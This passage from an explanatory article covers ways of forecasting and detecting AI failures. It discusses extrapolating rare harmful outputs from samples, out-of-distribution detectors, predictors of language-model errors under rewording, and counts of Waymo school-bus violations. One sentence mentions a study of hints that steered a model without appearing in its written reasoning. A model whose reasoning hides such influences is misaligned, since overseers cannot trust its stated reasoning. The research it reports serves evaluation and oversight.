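Suppose that the worst of 1,000 test queries produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts, and the tenth worst about twice in a million. A test that ran each query once would almost certainly miss the behaviour. But extending a line through those two points gives a forecast of one in 100 for the worst of 100,000 queries and one in ten for the worst of ten million, which would give a developer a reason to act before release.

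Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had sampled. In their tests on requests for dangerous information, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. Such forecasts are imprecise, but good enough to distinguish a failure that will probably never occur from one that will occur every day.

Like the rule of three, the method requires a sample that resembles later use. A new attack on the model or a viral puzzle changes which queries arrive. The straight line may also bend beyond the range anyone has checked. And the developer has to specify the behaviour in advance, so the method can predict that a known kind of failure will become common but can't reveal a kind nobody has thought of.

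### Recognising an unfamiliar input

If a system could detect inputs it can't handle, it could request help with failures that nobody had predicted. The Waymo car on 12 January requested help but received a wrong answer. ChatGPT's voice mode could have passed its letter-counting question to a stronger model but didn't. To be useful, this safeguard needs both a reliable signal of trouble and a reliable source of help.

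The simplest signal is confidence. A classifier computes a score z for each possible label and turns the scores into probabilities. With two labels,

p(cat) = exp(z_cat) / [exp(z_cat) + exp(z_dog)].

Scores of 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" give "cat" a probability of 99.3%. A confidence-based detector flags an input if the highest probability falls below a threshold. But the two probabilities always add up to 1, even for a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has a feature that the network uses to tell cats from dogs, the network may be very confident that it is a cat.

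A language model can also be confidently wrong about familiar things. In the distance test by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B gave odds of more than 300,000 to one in favour of walking to a car wash ten metres away, so no sensible confidence threshold would have flagged the answer.

Other detectors measure distance. They take the network's internal features for an input, h, and compare them with the average features μ of each class in the training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

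d = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)].

Here Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together, so a difference counts for more in a direction where training examples hardly differ. The detector flags an input that is far from every class. This can catch an aeroplane that gets a high confidence score, but only if the network's features distinguish aeroplanes from the training classes. Training a network only to separate cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn such features.

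Yucen Lily Li and colleagues make this argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). Confidence-based methods measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label, and distance-based methods measure how unusual the features are. Neither directly tests whether the input came from a different distribution. A classifier may be uncertain about a blurry photo of a cat even though such photos are common in its training data, and a photo of an aeroplane, which it was never trained on, may have features close to those of cats. They argue that larger models, more data and training on examples of outliers don't remove this mismatch. They also find limits in methods that model the inputs directly, without a classifier.

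Even a perfect test of whether an input comes from the training distribution would only partly help someone relying on the system. A network trained only on photographs may still classify a drawing correctly, so flagging the drawing would waste a person's time. The test could also miss failures on familiar inputs, such as the failures of Waymo's cars at school buses.

False alarms are also a problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs. Only about one flagged input in 500 will be unfamiliar. A person who checks them all will find that nearly every one is ordinary, which makes it hard to stay alert for the one that isn't.

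### Predicting failure from ordinary data and internal signals

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues tried to predict errors from how image classifiers represent ordinary pictures. They trained several types of network on CIFAR-10, froze the internal features, and fitted a new final layer to classify the different objects in CIFAR-100. Networks that represented each original class in fewer dimensions did worse on the new objects, perhaps because they had discarded details that didn't matter for the first task. Across five types of network, the correlation between this measure and accuracy on the new objects ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, compared with 0.12 to 0.76 for accuracy on CIFAR-10.

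The researchers then applied the idea to 20 published network designs, each available in an older version and a newer one with higher ImageNet accuracy. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy correctly predicted which version would do better on nine other sets of pictures only 37% of the time, compared with 73% for the new measures. This is a good reason not to choose a model by its headline score. But always picking the older version would have been right nearly 63% of the time, ties aside, so the new measures beat this simple rule by about ten points.

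The result also concerns how well features transfer to a new task after further training. It can help a developer choose between two networks, but a user can't use it to predict whether the next picture will be misclassified.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tried to predict individual failures in two language models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They took 500 multiple-choice questions and rewrote each in six ways meant to preserve the right answer, for instance by adding a red herring. On the questions each model had answered correctly in the original wording, Qwen got 8% of the rewrites wrong and Gemma got 7% wrong.

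Their predictor combines three numbers:

- the model's margin on the original question, meaning how far the right option scored above the best wrong one;
- how much the rewrite changed the model's internal activity at a chosen layer;
- how much that change grew or shrank over the next few layers.

The researchers tested the predictor on questions and kinds of rewrite that they had not used to fit it. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. The predictor scored 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

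An earlier version calculated from a middle layer whether the rewrite would push the model over the boundary to a wrong answer. It did much worse, scoring 0.683 for Qwen. The margin alone scored 0.869. Much of the final predictor's success therefore comes from the unsurprising fact that narrow decisions are easier to overturn.

Hu and colleagues also tried to repair failures by changing the model's internal activity. Their first rule for doing so gave no clear benefit across all the questions. A revised rule, tested on 250 new questions, repaired 13 of 27 failures, while random changes of the same size repaired none in 108 attempts. When they shuffled the answer options, 28 of 32 harmful rewrites caused a failure in only one of four orders and none did in all four, so the wording was only part of the cause. A separate experiment studied hints that influenced a model without appearing in its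 written reasoning, but its main causal test, which the researchers had specified in advance, failed.

The current predictor would be of little use in a chatbot because it needs the original question, a rewritten version and the right answer. A user supplies only one question and usually doesn't know the answer. Still, the work suggests that failures on different kinds of rewrite have something measurable in common, which someone might eventually turn into a warning signal.

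### Counting failures on the road

Without reliable warnings, developers and regulators depend on counts of past failures. The several counts for the school bus case measure different things.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the software fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| 24 | Violations that Austin's school district recorded, August 2025 to mid-January 2026 |
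| 9 | Violations that Atlanta's schools recorded, May 2025 to late January 2026 |
| 8 | Austin citations listed in NHTSA's filing of November 2026 |
| Confidential | All the incidents NHTSA identified |

The last two entries come from Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

Counts like these can prove that a failure exists, and a single well-documented case after a fix can prove that the failure still happens. With logs and video, investigators can sometimes establish the cause, as the NTSB did for the remote assistant's answer. Calculating a failure rate from the counts also requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

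The number of reports also depends on who is looking for failures. Austin's 519 buses all have cameras, a contractor's staff filter the footage, and the police decide which cases are violations. NHTSA learned through the media of the Atlanta incident that started the federal investigation. Publicity may lead people to report more incidents, while a summer holiday removes most school buses from the road. Citations can therefore rise or fall without any change in how well the cars drive. Chatbot failures are even harder to count, because most conversations are private.

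In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for most of the data needed for a proper estimate: how many stopped school buses each car had met, which software version was running at each incident, whether a remote assistant was involved, and when each relevant change took effect. With these records and dated encounter counts, analysts could compare violations per bus before and after each release, and separate the August fault from wrong answers by remote staff. Outsiders can't do this because NHTSA's totals are confidential.
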